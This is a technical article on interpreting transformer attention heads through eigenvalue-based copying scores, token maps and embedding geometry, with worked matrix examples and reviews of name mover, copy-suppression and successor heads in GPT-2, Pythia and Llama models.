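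The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. If all the non-zero eigenvalues of C are positive, the average diagonal entry must be positive too, so tokens raise their own logits on average. Individual tokens may still lower theirs. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show this:

C = [[−1, −2], [3, 4]].

A two-token map with rows [−1, −2] and [3, 4] has eigenvalues 1 and 2, which gives a perfect copying score of 1. But when the head attends to the first token, it lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the second's by 3. When it attends to the second token, it lowers the first's logit by 2 and raises the second's by 4. The head favours the second token whichever one it attends to, so it isn't really copying. Centring the map gives [[−2, −3], [2, 3]], which has eigenvalues 0 and 1, so the score is still 1.

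This can happen because the eigenvectors, (1, −1) and (2, −3), point in nearly the same direction, about 11 degrees apart. The first token is the vector (1, 0), which equals 3 × (1, −1) − (2, −3). The head leaves (1, −1) unchanged and doubles (2, −3), so it maps the first token to (3, −3) − (4, −6) = (−1, 3). The first coordinate changes sign even though the head preserves each eigenvector's direction.

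If C were symmetric, its eigenvectors could be chosen at right angles, and each diagonal entry would be a sum of eigenvalues multiplied by squares. With no negative eigenvalues, no token could then lower its own logit. *Coinductive guide to inductive transformer heads* (2023) concludes from positive eigenvalues that the value-output matrix is symmetric and positive definite. This doesn't follow, because the example above has positive eigenvalues and isn't symmetric.

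Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that such cases exist but still considered positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying, because these eigenvalues are unlikely to arise by chance and were consistent with the other checks. That seems reasonable for a first pass over many heads, but before making claims about what a head does to particular tokens, one should look at the entries for those tokens.

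### Other ways to measure copying

Elhage and colleagues also considered measures based on the diagonal, including how many of its entries are positive and how often a token raises itself more than any other token. The small maps below show how far these can disagree:

| Map | Copying score | Trace | Positive diagonal entries | Tokens that are their own top output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 1 | 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
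| [[−1, −2], [3, 4]] | 1 | 3 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| [[1, 2], [2, 1]] | 0.5 | 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| [[−0.5, 0.5], [0.5, −0.5]] | −1 | −1 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The last map is the centred version of the one above it, so the two have the same effect on the model's predictions. In both, attending to a token makes the other token more likely. But centring moves the copying score from 0.5 to −1 and turns every diagonal entry negative. The formula for the score has no centring step, so the result can depend on whether the software has already centred W_U. In a real head, centring makes only a rank-one change to a map of rank up to 64, and its effect on the score depends on how much the head raises or lowers all logits together.

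Counting how often a token is its own top output avoids this problem, because centring doesn't change the order within a column. But the test is strict. A head that attends to "Mary" and raises " Mary" slightly more than "Mary" fails, so researchers often accept a token anywhere among its own top few outputs. The same count can measure the opposite behaviour, where a head lowers the token it attends to. *Copy Suppression* found that for 84.70 per cent of GPT-2 small's tokens, the token itself was among the ten outputs that head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero) lowered most when attending to it. For 98.86 per cent, the token was in the bottom 5 per cent of its own column. These figures are easier to interpret than a score of, say, −0.9, because they give the share of tokens that fit the description.

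*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) describes and adapts a related measure that Wang and colleagues used for their name mover heads. The measure applies the head's value-output map and then the unembedding to the residual-stream vector after the first MLP layer, and checks whether a chosen keyword is among the top five tokens. The score is the percentage of keywords that pass. The keyword can differ from the input token, so to find heads that continue sequences, one can feed in a number and check for the next number. Because the vectors come from actual prompts, the measure includes some of the context that the token map omits, but it covers only the prompts tested.

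The trace is quicker to compute, but it depends on the head's strength as well as on how much the head copies. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, used it to look for copying heads in Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat as part of a study of why models contradict the documents they are given to answer from. Their score combines a ranking of heads by the absolute value of the trace with a second ranking based on Gershgorin disks, which are circles centred on the matrix's diagonal entries that together contain all its eigenvalues.

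Taking the absolute value is hard to justify, because a head that strongly suppresses what it attends to then ranks as high as one that strongly copies it. The disks add little for a matrix of this size. Each disk's radius is the sum of the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries in its row, and Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens. If those absolute values average a thousandth of the diagonal entry, the radius is 32 times the diagonal entry, and the disk extends far into the negative numbers.

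The ranking picked out heads that matter for this task, but the evidence doesn't show that those heads copy. Across the model's 1,024 heads, the ranking had a correlation of 0.41 with the difference in a head's measured use of the supplied document between truthful and false answers. When Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of the top 32 heads with random noise, the loss on truthful answers changed more than when they did the same to other heads in the same layers.

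The copying score keeps the sign, so it can identify suppression. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) used it on a small model trained on sequences in which each term is a linear function of the previous one plus a constant. Every second-layer head had a value-output matrix that looked like a negative identity matrix, and the score confirmed that the heads subtract what they attend to.

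### Induction heads

An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary", an induction head at the second "Mary" attends to "Smith" and raises the logit for "Smith". Elhage and colleagues found these heads in two-layer models and used eigenvalues to test their explanation of how the heads work.

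According to that explanation, a first-layer head at "Smith" attends to the previous token and writes information about "Mary" into the stream. The induction head's keys read this information, so its query from the second "Mary" finds a match at "Smith". The matching step has its own token table,

W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev W_E,

where W_OV^prev belongs to the first-layer head. The row is the current token and the column is the token before the source. If the explanation is right, each token should match itself, so this table should have mostly positive eigenvalues. So should the induction head's token map C, because the head has to copy what it finds. All the induction heads had scores near the maximum on both.

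The researchers had picked these heads because they interacted strongly with the first-layer head, but this did not make the test circular. Strength has no sign, so a strong interaction could just as well have produced negative eigenvalues. The researchers later found a bug in their measure of strength. The faulty measure was especially sensitive to the kind of interaction that induction heads need, and the corrected one showed that two of the heads also used another first-layer head. Both versions measure only size, so the argument about sign still holds.

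The heads' behavior on sequences of random tokens repeated three times also supported the explanation: they attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current token. Because the tokens were random, ordinary statistics about which words follow each other couldn't have helped. A high copying score alone doesn't identify an induction head, since most heads in the one-layer model had high scores, but induction heads appeared only in models with at least two attention layers.

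### A model with eight tokens

In October 2025, Rabin Adhikari applied the same score to models small enough to read in full. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* uses a simplified version of the Mary and John task. Each sequence has a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, a second marker, and the name that wasn't repeated. With six possible names, there are 60 sequences, and every training batch contained all of them. The models have an eight-token vocabulary, an eight-dimensional residual stream, and no MLP layers or normalisation.

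A one-layer model with a single head failed, and its 8 × 8 token map helps explain why. Each name strongly raised its own logit and slightly lowered the other's, so the head copied well. But the head attended about equally to the two names at the start, which left each name at roughly 50 per cent.

With two heads of width 4, the model solved every sequence. One head had a copying score of 1 and the other 0.55. Adhikari compared each head's output with the embeddings of the correct and incorrect names. The output of the head with a score of 1 pointed mostly along the sum of the two embeddings. The other head's output pointed mostly along the correct name's embedding minus the incorrect one's, though it also had a component along the sum. Adding the two outputs strengthens the correct name and cancels the incorrect one.

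The score of 0.55 alone wouldn't have revealed this. Half of that head's eigenvalues were positive and the other half were complex with negative real parts, which fits a mixture of copying and subtracting but could fit other behaviours too. Only the comparison with the name embeddings showed what the head was subtracting.

Adhikari also computed the score for the query-key matrices. It was −0.06 for the copying head and −0.65 for the other, which Adhikari interpreted as a sign that the second head's attention is mainly inhibitory. That interpretation is doubtful because most of what the eigenvalues summarise never affects the answer. The model predicts the answer only at the second marker, which is always the same token in the same position, and since the model has one layer, the query there is identical for all 60 sequences.

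The model also relied on position. When Adhikari trained the same two-head design without position vectors, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to about 70 per cent.

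## When do the token map and the residual-stream map agree?

A researcher can compute a head's eigenvalues, and from them its copying score, using either the token map C or the value-output map W_OV. The two results can differ in size and even sign. The comparison and small numerical examples below are new and unpublished, but they use only standard matrix algebra.

### One matrix separates the eigenvalues

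Swapping the order of two factors leaves the non-zero eigenvalues of their product unchanged. To see why, suppose AB v = λ v and λ isn't zero. Multiplying both sides by B gives BA (B v) = λ (B v), so BA also has the eigenvalue λ, with eigenvector B v. (B v can't be zero, because AB v would then be zero too.)

The token map is a product of two thin matrices, C = (W_U W_O)(W_V W_E). Swapping them shows that its non-zero eigenvalues are those of a d_head × d_head matrix:

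W_V (W_E W_U) W_O.

In the same way, the non-zero eigenvalues of W_OV = W_O W_V are those of

W_V W_O.

The only difference is G = W_E W_U, a d_model × d_model matrix that is the same for every head in the model. If e_t is the embedding of token t and u_t is its row of W_U, then

G x = Σ_t (u_t · x) e_t.

G therefore takes a stream vector, scores it against every token, and sums the token embeddings weighted by those scores. Every token in the vocabulary counts equally, however rarely it occurs.

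If G is a multiple of the identity, αI, every eigenvalue of C is α times an eigenvalue of W_OV. Positive scaling doesn't affect the copying score, so both maps have the same score if α is positive. If α is negative, the score changes sign.

This condition is stricter than necessary, because G appears only between W_V and W_O. The two spectra agree up to scale whenever W_V G W_O equals α W_V W_O. In GPT-2 small, this equation constrains 4,096 numbers, while G has 589,824 entries. Because W_V and W_O differ between heads, the spectra may agree for one head and disagree for another in the same model.

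Even when G is close to the identity, the two maps can have very different eigenvalues, because a small change to a matrix can shift its eigenvalues a lot. For example, the matrix [[0, 100], [0, 0]] has only zero eigenvalues, but changing the lower-left entry to 0.01 makes them 1 and −1. Both 64 × 64 matrices are quick to compute, and comparing their eigenvalues is safer than judging by how close G looks to the identity.

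### Copying the stream and copying tokens

Take a stream with one dimension and a vocabulary of two tokens, "tick" and "tock". Let W_E = [1, −1] and W_U = [−1, 1]ᵀ, and let the head have W_OV = 1. The head copies the stream exactly, and its only eigenvalue is 1. Its token map is

C = [[−1, 1], [1, −1]],

with eigenvalues 0 and −2. When the head attends to "tick", it lowers the logit of "tick" by 1 and raises that of "tock" by 1. The copying score is 1 for W_OV and −1 for C. G is the single number −2, which accounts for the whole difference.

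Both scores are correct. This model's embedding and unembedding are set up for text that alternates between "tick" and "tock", so even without the head, the model predicts "tock" after "tick". The head makes the same prediction from the vector for an earlier "tick".

The same can happen in trained models. A head that copies the residual stream unchanged has the token map W_U W_E, which in small models is roughly a next-token table, so the head may not appear to copy in token space.

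In deeper models, W_U W_E isn't a good next-token table. Elhage and colleagues expected this, because other parts of a larger model also learn which tokens follow which, and W_U W_E only has to supply what they leave out. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) looked for small subsets of a model's weights that predict the next token from the current one alone. The embeddings and unembeddings didn't reproduce those predictions by themselves, but they contained much of what was needed. In a version of EleutherAI's Pythia 1B with trained embeddings and unembeddings but random weights everywhere else, the search found a subset whose predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the true next-token statistics.

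### Models with separate embeddings and unembeddings

Models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding have tied embeddings. Tying saves parameters, which matters most in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues calculate in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) that the embedding and unembedding matrices together make up 73.4 per cent of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model but only 9.2 per cent of the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

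GPT-2 and Gemma tie their embeddings, while Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and all the Pythia models don't. Alibaba's Qwen3 models tie them if they have 4 billion parameters or fewer, but not if they have 8 billion or more. You can't always tell from the family name, since *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 among the tied models.

If the embeddings are untied, nothing in the architecture makes G resemble the identity. Its trace is the sum of the dot products u_t · e_t over all tokens, so if G were αI, then α would be this sum divided by d_model. Lopardo and colleagues measured the cosine between each token's embedding and unembedding, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They also looked for the rotation, and then the unrestricted linear map, that best aligned the embeddings with the unembeddings. The mean cosines were:

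| Untied model | As trained | After a rotation | After a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B-0724 | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.001 | 0.456 | 0.518 |

*Representational Capacity* (2026) also found that the two vectors are largely orthogonal in several untied models. It interprets this as the layers gradually moving information from an input space to a different output space.

A mean cosine gives only a rough sense of the trace's scale, because long vectors count for more in the trace. Suppose a model has 50,000 tokens, a width of 2,000, vectors of length 1, and a mean cosine of 0.012. Then α is 0.3. If the vectors were otherwise random, the rest of G would have eigenvalues with absolute values of up to about 5, so αI would be a minor component of G. Real embeddings aren't random, but the estimate is a reason not to assume that G is close to αI in an untied model.

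The higher cosines after rotation suggest that the two sets of vectors have partly the same arrangement but are oriented differently. Some improvement would occur by chance. Fitting a linear map between two unrelated random matrices of Pythia-2.8B's size, and testing it on the tokens used to fit it, should give a mean cosine of about 0.23. The measured values are well above 0.23 and well below 1.

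A vocabulary of four seasons shows how a rotation affects the copying score. Let the embeddings be (1, 0) for "spring", (0, 1) for "summer", (−1, 0) for "autumn" and (0, −1) for "winter". Let each season's unembedding be the embedding of the season before it. Every token's two vectors are then at right angles, and

G = [[0, −2], [2, 0]],

which is a quarter turn multiplied by 2. A head with W_OV = I copies the stream perfectly, but in token space it promotes the next season. Its token map has the non-zero eigenvalues 2i and −2i, so the copying score is 0.

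A head that promotes the season it attends to has to map each embedding to the matching unembedding, which takes a quarter turn in the other direction. The token map of this second head has eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and 0, for a score of 1, but its W_OV has eigenvalues i and −i, for a score of 0. In an untied model, positive eigenvalues of W_OV are evidence that a head preserves what it reads, perhaps for a later layer, and positive eigenvalues of C are evidence that it promotes the tokens it attends to. The second head promotes these tokens without preserving what it reads, while the first head does the reverse.

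Layers before the head may already have converted a token's embedding into its unembedding. If the residual-stream vector at "spring" contains the unembedding of "spring" by the time a late head reads it, the head can promote "spring" by copying that vector. The token map C doesn't capture this because it starts from the raw embedding.

Cosines between pairs of vectors also don't show whether the embeddings and unembeddings occupy the same dimensions. In the seasons example, they share the whole plane. Elhage and colleagues tested this in their models by stacking the two normalised matrices and finding the directions in which the combined set varied most. Both matrices used some of these directions, but only one matrix used each of the others. A head can copy a token's vector faithfully along a direction that only the embeddings use without directly affecting any logit.

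### Tied embeddings

With tied embeddings, W_U is W_E transposed, so G = W_E W_Eᵀ, which is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. A head that copies the stream has |e_s|² on the diagonal of C, so every token raises its own logit, and the "tick" and "tock" example can't occur. Another token's logit may still rise more if its embedding is longer and points in a similar direction.

If W_OV is also symmetric and W_E has full rank, C and W_OV have the same number of positive eigenvalues and the same number of negative ones. For other heads, the signs can still disagree. Let a tied model have two tokens with the embeddings (3, 0) and (0, 1), and let

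W_OV = [[−1, −2], [2, 3]], which gives C = [[−9, −6], [6, 3]].

W_OV has the eigenvalue 1 twice and C has −3 twice, so the copying score is 1 in the residual stream and −1 in token space. The diagonal of W_OV reverses the first coordinate and triples the second, so it adds up to 2. In C, the first coordinate counts nine times as much because the first embedding is three times as long, so the diagonal adds up to −6. Comparing the two spectra head by head would show how often the copying score changes sign in practice.

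The problem in this example is that the embeddings extend further in one direction than in the other. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* calls an embedding matrix isotropic if E Eᵀ = αI, which for a tied model is the same condition as G = αI. It cites several studies that found real embedding matrices to be far from isotropic, but argues that GPT-2's is isotropic enough for reading short lists of top tokens.

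The experiment with shortened token lists that supports this argument also gives evidence about G. For full lists, the product would be xᵀ G y, which matches the product of the original vectors, xᵀ y, up to scale only if G is close to αI. In GPT-2 medium, the transpose performed worse and worse as the lists grew to 30,000 tokens. This suggests that G is not close to αI in that model, even though the short lists are usable.

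*How Does Attention Help?* (2026) subtracted the average embedding from GPT-2 small's embedding matrix and found between 10 and 30 singular values clearly above the rest, which quickly levelled off. If the embeddings were independent random vectors, random-matrix theory predicts that all the eigenvalues of G would lie between about 0.77 and 1.26 times their average. The eigenvalues of G are the squares of the embedding matrix's singular values, so they are more uneven than the singular values. If a head reads and writes along one of the directions with a large eigenvalue in G, the head's corresponding eigenvalue will be larger relative to its others in C than in W_OV.

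The centred spectrum is the relevant one for predictions, because centring W_U doesn't change them. Once W_U is centred, also centring the embeddings leaves G unchanged, because subtracting an average twice has the same effect as subtracting it once.

A model's stored embedding and unembedding weights can be tied even when the matrices used to compute C are not. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) multiplies the unembedding by the gain of the final LayerNorm before analysing it. After this step in GPT-2, W_U is no longer exactly W_E transposed, so G is generally no longer symmetric.

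Tying also changes the embeddings. Lopardo and colleagues found that the shared matrix of a tied OLMo-1B model was closer to the unembedding of an untied version than to its embedding, with mean cosines of 0.719 and 0.525 after the best linear alignment. They traced this to training, where about 70 per cent of the gradient that reached the shared matrix in the first 1,000 steps came from its role in the output.

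With the input gradient multiplied by five, the cosine with the untied embedding rose from 0.216 to 0.222 and the cosine with the unembedding fell from 0.384 to 0.369. The shifts are in the expected direction but small, and each setting had only one training run. If the finding holds more generally, the input side of C in a tied model uses vectors shaped mainly for predicting tokens, and the first layers must take those vectors as input.

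### Singular values depend on two other matrices

The swapping rule doesn't hold for singular values. If A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and B = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], then AB is zero, but BA equals A, which has a singular value of 1.

This difference caused a bug that Elhage and colleagues found in their measure of how strongly heads interact. They meant to compute the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries and is determined by its singular values. To save time, their software first swapped the factors of the matrix product, which preserves the nonzero eigenvalues but can change the singular values and the norm.

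To compare the singular values of C and W_OV correctly, start from the fact that the squared singular values of C are the eigenvalues of C Cᵀ. Writing this out and moving W_U from the front to the back gives the same non-zero eigenvalues as

W_OV (W_E W_Eᵀ) W_OVᵀ (W_Uᵀ W_U).

W_E W_Eᵀ weights the directions that the head reads, and W_Uᵀ W_U weights the directions that it writes. Suppose the SVD of W_OV has just one term, with strength σ, a unit input direction b and a unit output direction a. The corresponding singular value of C is

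σ × √(Σ_s (b · e_s)²) × √(Σ_t (u_t · a)²).

The first square root is large if many embeddings have a large component along b, and the second is large if writing along a changes many logits. If W_OV has several terms, the two weightings can also mix them, so the singular vectors of C generally don't match those of W_OV one to one.

If both weighting matrices are multiples of the identity, the singular values of C and W_OV agree up to scale. In the seasons example, both equal 2I, so the singular values agree even though the eigenvalues don't.

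### A strong effect that the token map doesn't show

Now take a stream with three dimensions and two tokens. The embeddings are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and each token's unembedding is the same as its embedding. Let

W_OV = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 0, 0], [0, 10, 0]].

The head copies the first coordinate, and it multiplies the second by 10 and writes it into the third. Its token map is

C = [[1, 0], [0, 0]].

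W_OV has a squared Frobenius norm of 101, and 100 of that comes from the entry that writes into the third dimension. C leaves this entry out because the third dimension has no direct effect on the logits, so C shows only weak copying of the first token and no effect from the second. A later head could still read the third dimension and depend on it completely.

The eigenvalues don't distinguish W_OV from C, because both matrices have 1 as their only non-zero eigenvalue and so have a copying score of 1. Their singular values do differ, since W_OV has non-zero singular values of 10 and 1, while the only non-zero singular value of C is 1.

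Studies of small models have found something similar on the embedding side. In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, an average of 84.15 per cent of what the model's first-layer value-output maps moved lay outside the span of the embeddings. The heads appeared to copy within that span while also writing to the rest of the stream, which is why their matrices didn't look like identity matrices.

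In a large language model, W_U usually has full rank, or nearly so, so almost every direction has some effect on the logits, though for some directions the effect is very small. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studies these weak directions in Meta's Llama 2 models. The unembedding matrix of the 13-billion-parameter model has one very large singular value, whose direction tracks how frequent each token is. The other singular values decline steeply only at the very end. The embedding matrix has a similar spectrum, but its largest singular value is only about twice the next.

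Cancedda calls the 5 per cent of directions with the smallest singular values "dark". In the 13-billion-parameter model, these span 256 of the 5,120 dimensions. The output matrices of some heads in the 70-billion-parameter model write largely into the dark directions, much like the head in the example.

An early MLP layer in the 13-billion-parameter model writes a long, almost entirely dark vector at the first position, and heads attend to that position when they have nothing useful to move. This is called an attention sink. Removing the dark directions from the stream after that layer made predictions much worse. When Cancedda kept them and instead removed the next-faintest quarter of all directions after layer 12, the average loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

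One experiment swapped the dark parts of the residual stream between texts, leaving the first position intact, and indicated that the model uses them mainly for attention sinks. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) points out that this did not settle what dark directions do at later tokens, and it searches them for signs of how much a model relies on its context.

Other work suggests that these directions also influence predictions more directly. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) removed individual learned features aligned with the ten faintest directions. For some features, this changed the spread of the model's predictions much more than removing random features did. *The Smallest Singular Directions* argues that such directions matter disproportionately for next-token prediction.

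These findings are compatible with Cancedda's definition, which measures the effect on the logits per unit of length. A long enough vector can have a sizeable effect even along a direction where the effect per unit is small. C accounts for the length of the vector the head writes when it reads an embedding, but leaves out any effect that passes through a later layer.

### What survives a change of coordinates

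An invertible change of coordinates R replaces W_OV with R W_OV R⁻¹ and leaves C unchanged. By the swapping rule, R W_OV R⁻¹ has the same eigenvalues as W_OV. The singular values stay the same for every head only if R is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with a uniform rescaling.

| Quantity | Any invertible change | Rotation or reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Entries, eigenvalues and singular values of C | same | same |
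| Eigenvalues of W_OV | same | same |
| Singular values of W_OV | can change | same |
| Entries of W_OV | can change | can change |

The share of 100/101 in the three-dimensional example therefore depends on how the third coordinate is scaled. Suppose we store that coordinate at a tenth of its size and have every later layer multiply it by 10 when reading it. Without normalisation, the model behaves exactly as before, but the entry of 10 in W_OV becomes 1, and the share that C can't show falls to one half.

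Normalisation rules out this kind of rescaling because R then has to preserve length. For RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the coordinates, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) therefore limits its argument about equivalent models to rotations and reflections. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses the freedom to apply these transformations to compress models by deleting rows and columns.

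Standard LayerNorm permits fewer rotations than RMSNorm. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Folding that subtraction into the neighbouring matrices turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm and restores the full set of rotations. It therefore makes sense to report the singular values of W_OV, and shares based on them, in models with either kind of normalisation once this folding is done.

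Changing the basis of a head's value vectors changes the entries of W_V G W_O and W_V W_O but not their eigenvalues. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes this change of basis among other symmetries.

Invariance is especially useful for comparing models trained separately, since their streams have no coordinates in common. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* tested this with pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seed. It correlated the weight vectors of one model with those of the other and matched up the layers that were most alike. Layers tended to match the layer with the same number in the other model when the vectors were first multiplied by their own model's embedding matrix, but the matches looked random with the raw weights. The experiment used the vectors that make up W_V and W_O, among others, rather than whole token maps, but the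 same reasoning applies to C if both models have the same tokeniser. One can compare the eigenvalues of W_OV even between models with different vocabularies.

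## What has the token map revealed in trained language models?

The most detailed findings concern a few heads in GPT-2 small that copy or suppress names and other words. Later studies searched whole models, first for heads that continue sequences such as the days of the week, and then for heads that implement any of 20 kinds of relation between words. The models in these studies came out between 2019 and 2024.

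### Name mover heads

Wang and colleagues found the name mover heads by running GPT-2 small rather than by reading its weights. In a sentence about Mary and John, they replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence about three unrelated people. The replacement could affect the logits directly or through MLP layers, but not through other heads. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. Replacing the output of head 10.7 or 11.10 widened the gap, so these two heads normally push against the right answer, and Wang and colleagues called them negative name mover heads.

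Across 500 examples, the more attention a name mover head gave a name, the more it wrote along that name's unembedding vector, with a correlation above 0.81.

To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers applied W_OV and W_U to the vectors of names, using the top-five test that *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* later adapted. Over 1,000 samples, each of the three heads passed more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The researchers ran the same check on the negative heads with the sign of W_OV reversed, and these passed 98 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for an average head.

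Only the experiments on the running model, not this test, showed that the heads attend to names and that the logits depend on them.

Wang and colleagues also found backup heads, which copy names into the output mainly when the usual name movers are missing. These backups make removal experiments harder to interpret, because removing a head that normally contributes most to the model's answer may barely change that answer.

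### The effective embedding

The vectors in this test come from after the first MLP layer. Most later studies likewise use the effective embedding instead of the raw one. If F is the matrix whose column for token s is MLP_0(e_s), the output of the first MLP layer when its input is the embedding of s, the token map becomes

C_eff = W_U W_OV F.

The main reason is that by the time a head in layer 9 reads the vector for "Mary", the first MLP layer has already added its output. That layer also seems to matter more than the others. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well when they removed any single MLP layer except the first.

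Tied embeddings may be another reason. Lopardo and colleagues' results suggest that training shapes GPT-2's shared vectors mainly for prediction. If so, the first MLP layer is a natural place for the model to turn them into more useful input representations.

Studies differ in what they include in a token's vector. Wang and colleagues used the whole residual stream vector from real prompts, which contains the original embedding and the first attention layer's output as well as the MLP layer's output. *Copy Suppression* uses only the MLP layer's output, with the embeddings as its input. This gives each token the same vector in any text, but it leaves out any information the first attention layer moves between positions.

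The MLP layer is nonlinear, but the algebra changes little because one can compute F once and treat it as a fixed matrix. C_eff still has rank at most 64 in GPT-2 small. Its non-zero eigenvalues are those of W_V (F W_U) W_O, so F W_U replaces G = W_E W_U. In a tied model G is symmetric, but F W_U generally isn't. So even in GPT-2, a head that copies the stream perfectly no longer has to raise the logit of the token it attends to.

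### Copy suppression

One of the negative name movers, head 10.7, does much the same thing in ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love", which has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". *Copy Suppression* describes this as the head's main role.

The researchers first looked at text from OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5 per cent of predictions on which the head had the largest effect, which accounted for half of its total benefit to the model. They counted a case as copy suppression if it met all of these conditions:

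- The stream entering the head already had an earlier word among its top ten predictions, according to the logit lens.
- That word was one of the two that the head attended to most.
- It was also one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

In 80 per cent of the sample, all three held.

In the effective token map, 84.70 per cent of tokens are among their own ten most suppressed outputs. In cases from real text where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24 per cent of the time. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts every token once and the second counts common tokens more often. But they are close enough to suggest that the map describes this head well, even though the head is in the eleventh of twelve blocks and reads vectors that the first ten have changed.

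To study the head's attention, the researchers built a different table. They used unembedding vectors as queries and effective embeddings as keys, because the head has to find an earlier copy of the word that the model is about to predict. For 95.72 per cent of tokens, the best match was the token itself. In a tied model, this could happen just because the head matches similar vectors. But tokens matched themselves much less well when the researchers used effective embeddings on both sides, which counts against that explanation.

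They then measured how much of the head's effect this account captures. They kept the head's output only from the 5 per cent of source tokens that the residual stream at the current position predicted most strongly. For each of these tokens, they kept only the part of the output along the token's own unembedding vector, and only if it was negative. They replaced everything else with averages and compared the model's predictions with the originals using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. As a baseline, they replaced the head's entire direct effect with an average.

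The simplified head preserved 76.9 per cent of the effect. Restricting only the output preserved 81.1 per cent, and restricting only the attention preserved 95.2 per cent. The 81.1 per cent figure matters most for the token map, because the restricted output keeps only the suppression of the source token, which corresponds to the map's diagonal. The off-diagonal entries together add less than a fifth of the effect on this measure.

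Head 10.7 is unusually well suited to token-space analysis because most of its effect on the model's loss comes through its direct contribution to the logits. The researchers found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker ones in Pythia models, but didn't work out how those heads operate in the same detail.

Copy suppression also explains some of the compensation that makes removal experiments hard to interpret. Removing the name movers makes the model predict the name less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. In the Mary and John task, the two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation by later heads.

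### Successor heads

A head can also turn a token into a different one. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) searched for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "January" into "February" and "1" into "2". They used eight sequences, including number words, letters and abbreviated months.

Gould and colleagues computed each head's effective token map and looked at the column for each token in sequences such as the days of the week. "Monday" passes if "Tuesday" has the highest entry of any day in that column. A head's successor score is the share of tokens that pass, and they called it a successor head if more than half did. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

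The test compares tokens only within a sequence, so "Monday" would pass even if the head raised "the" much more than "Tuesday". Still, a head that responded at random would pass for about one day in seven and almost never for the numbers up to 200, so a score above one half is very unlikely to be chance. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* uses a version that is stricter in this respect, because the next item has to be among the top five tokens in the whole vocabulary.

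A single linear map can increment several sequences if their tokens share some structure. In Pythia 1.4B, Gould and colleagues found that the effective embeddings combine information about a token's place in its sequence and which sequence it belongs to. They learned to separate the two parts, then combined the place of a Roman numeral with other sequences. For example, the place of "III" combined with the sequence of "Monday" gave "Wednesday". This worked even though they had not used Roman numerals to learn the separation, and it failed only for I, V and X, which are also letters.

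They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned features. Some features represented the last digit of a number, so "2", "32" and "172" shared one. Editing these features could change the head's output. For example, subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made "eighth" the head's top choice among the ordinals. When the new digit was larger than the old one, the edits worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers from 20 to 29 and in 53 per cent for months. They did much worse when the new digit was smaller. The token map helps explain why, since the head raises all later items in a sequence, not just the next one, more than earlier items. The edits also failed for days and letters, so the features are only part of the mechanism.

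The successor score doesn't measure what else a head does. To find out, Gould and colleagues ran Pythia 1.4B on 128 passages of ordinary text and replaced the direct effect of its strongest successor head with an average. Continuing a sequence accounted for 38.2 per cent of the head's benefit to the model. The head also completed acronyms. For example, it might attend to "Defense" and help the model predict "OSD". Searching the token map for successors would not have revealed this, because the search only checks the entries for sequences the researchers chose.

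*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looked for successor heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each have about a billion active parameters. It screened heads by attention patterns instead of token maps. All three models continued sequences correctly in 76 to 81 per cent of prompts. In the two OLMo models, the top candidates put at least 78 per cent of their attention on the current token, which is where a successor head should attend. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate put 91 per cent on the previous token and 7 per cent on the current one.

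The paper concludes that Pythia's mechanism has a different structure. The screen may also have picked the wrong head, because where a head attends doesn't determine what it writes. The effective token map of the Pythia head would help distinguish these explanations.

### Reading heads without a hypothesis

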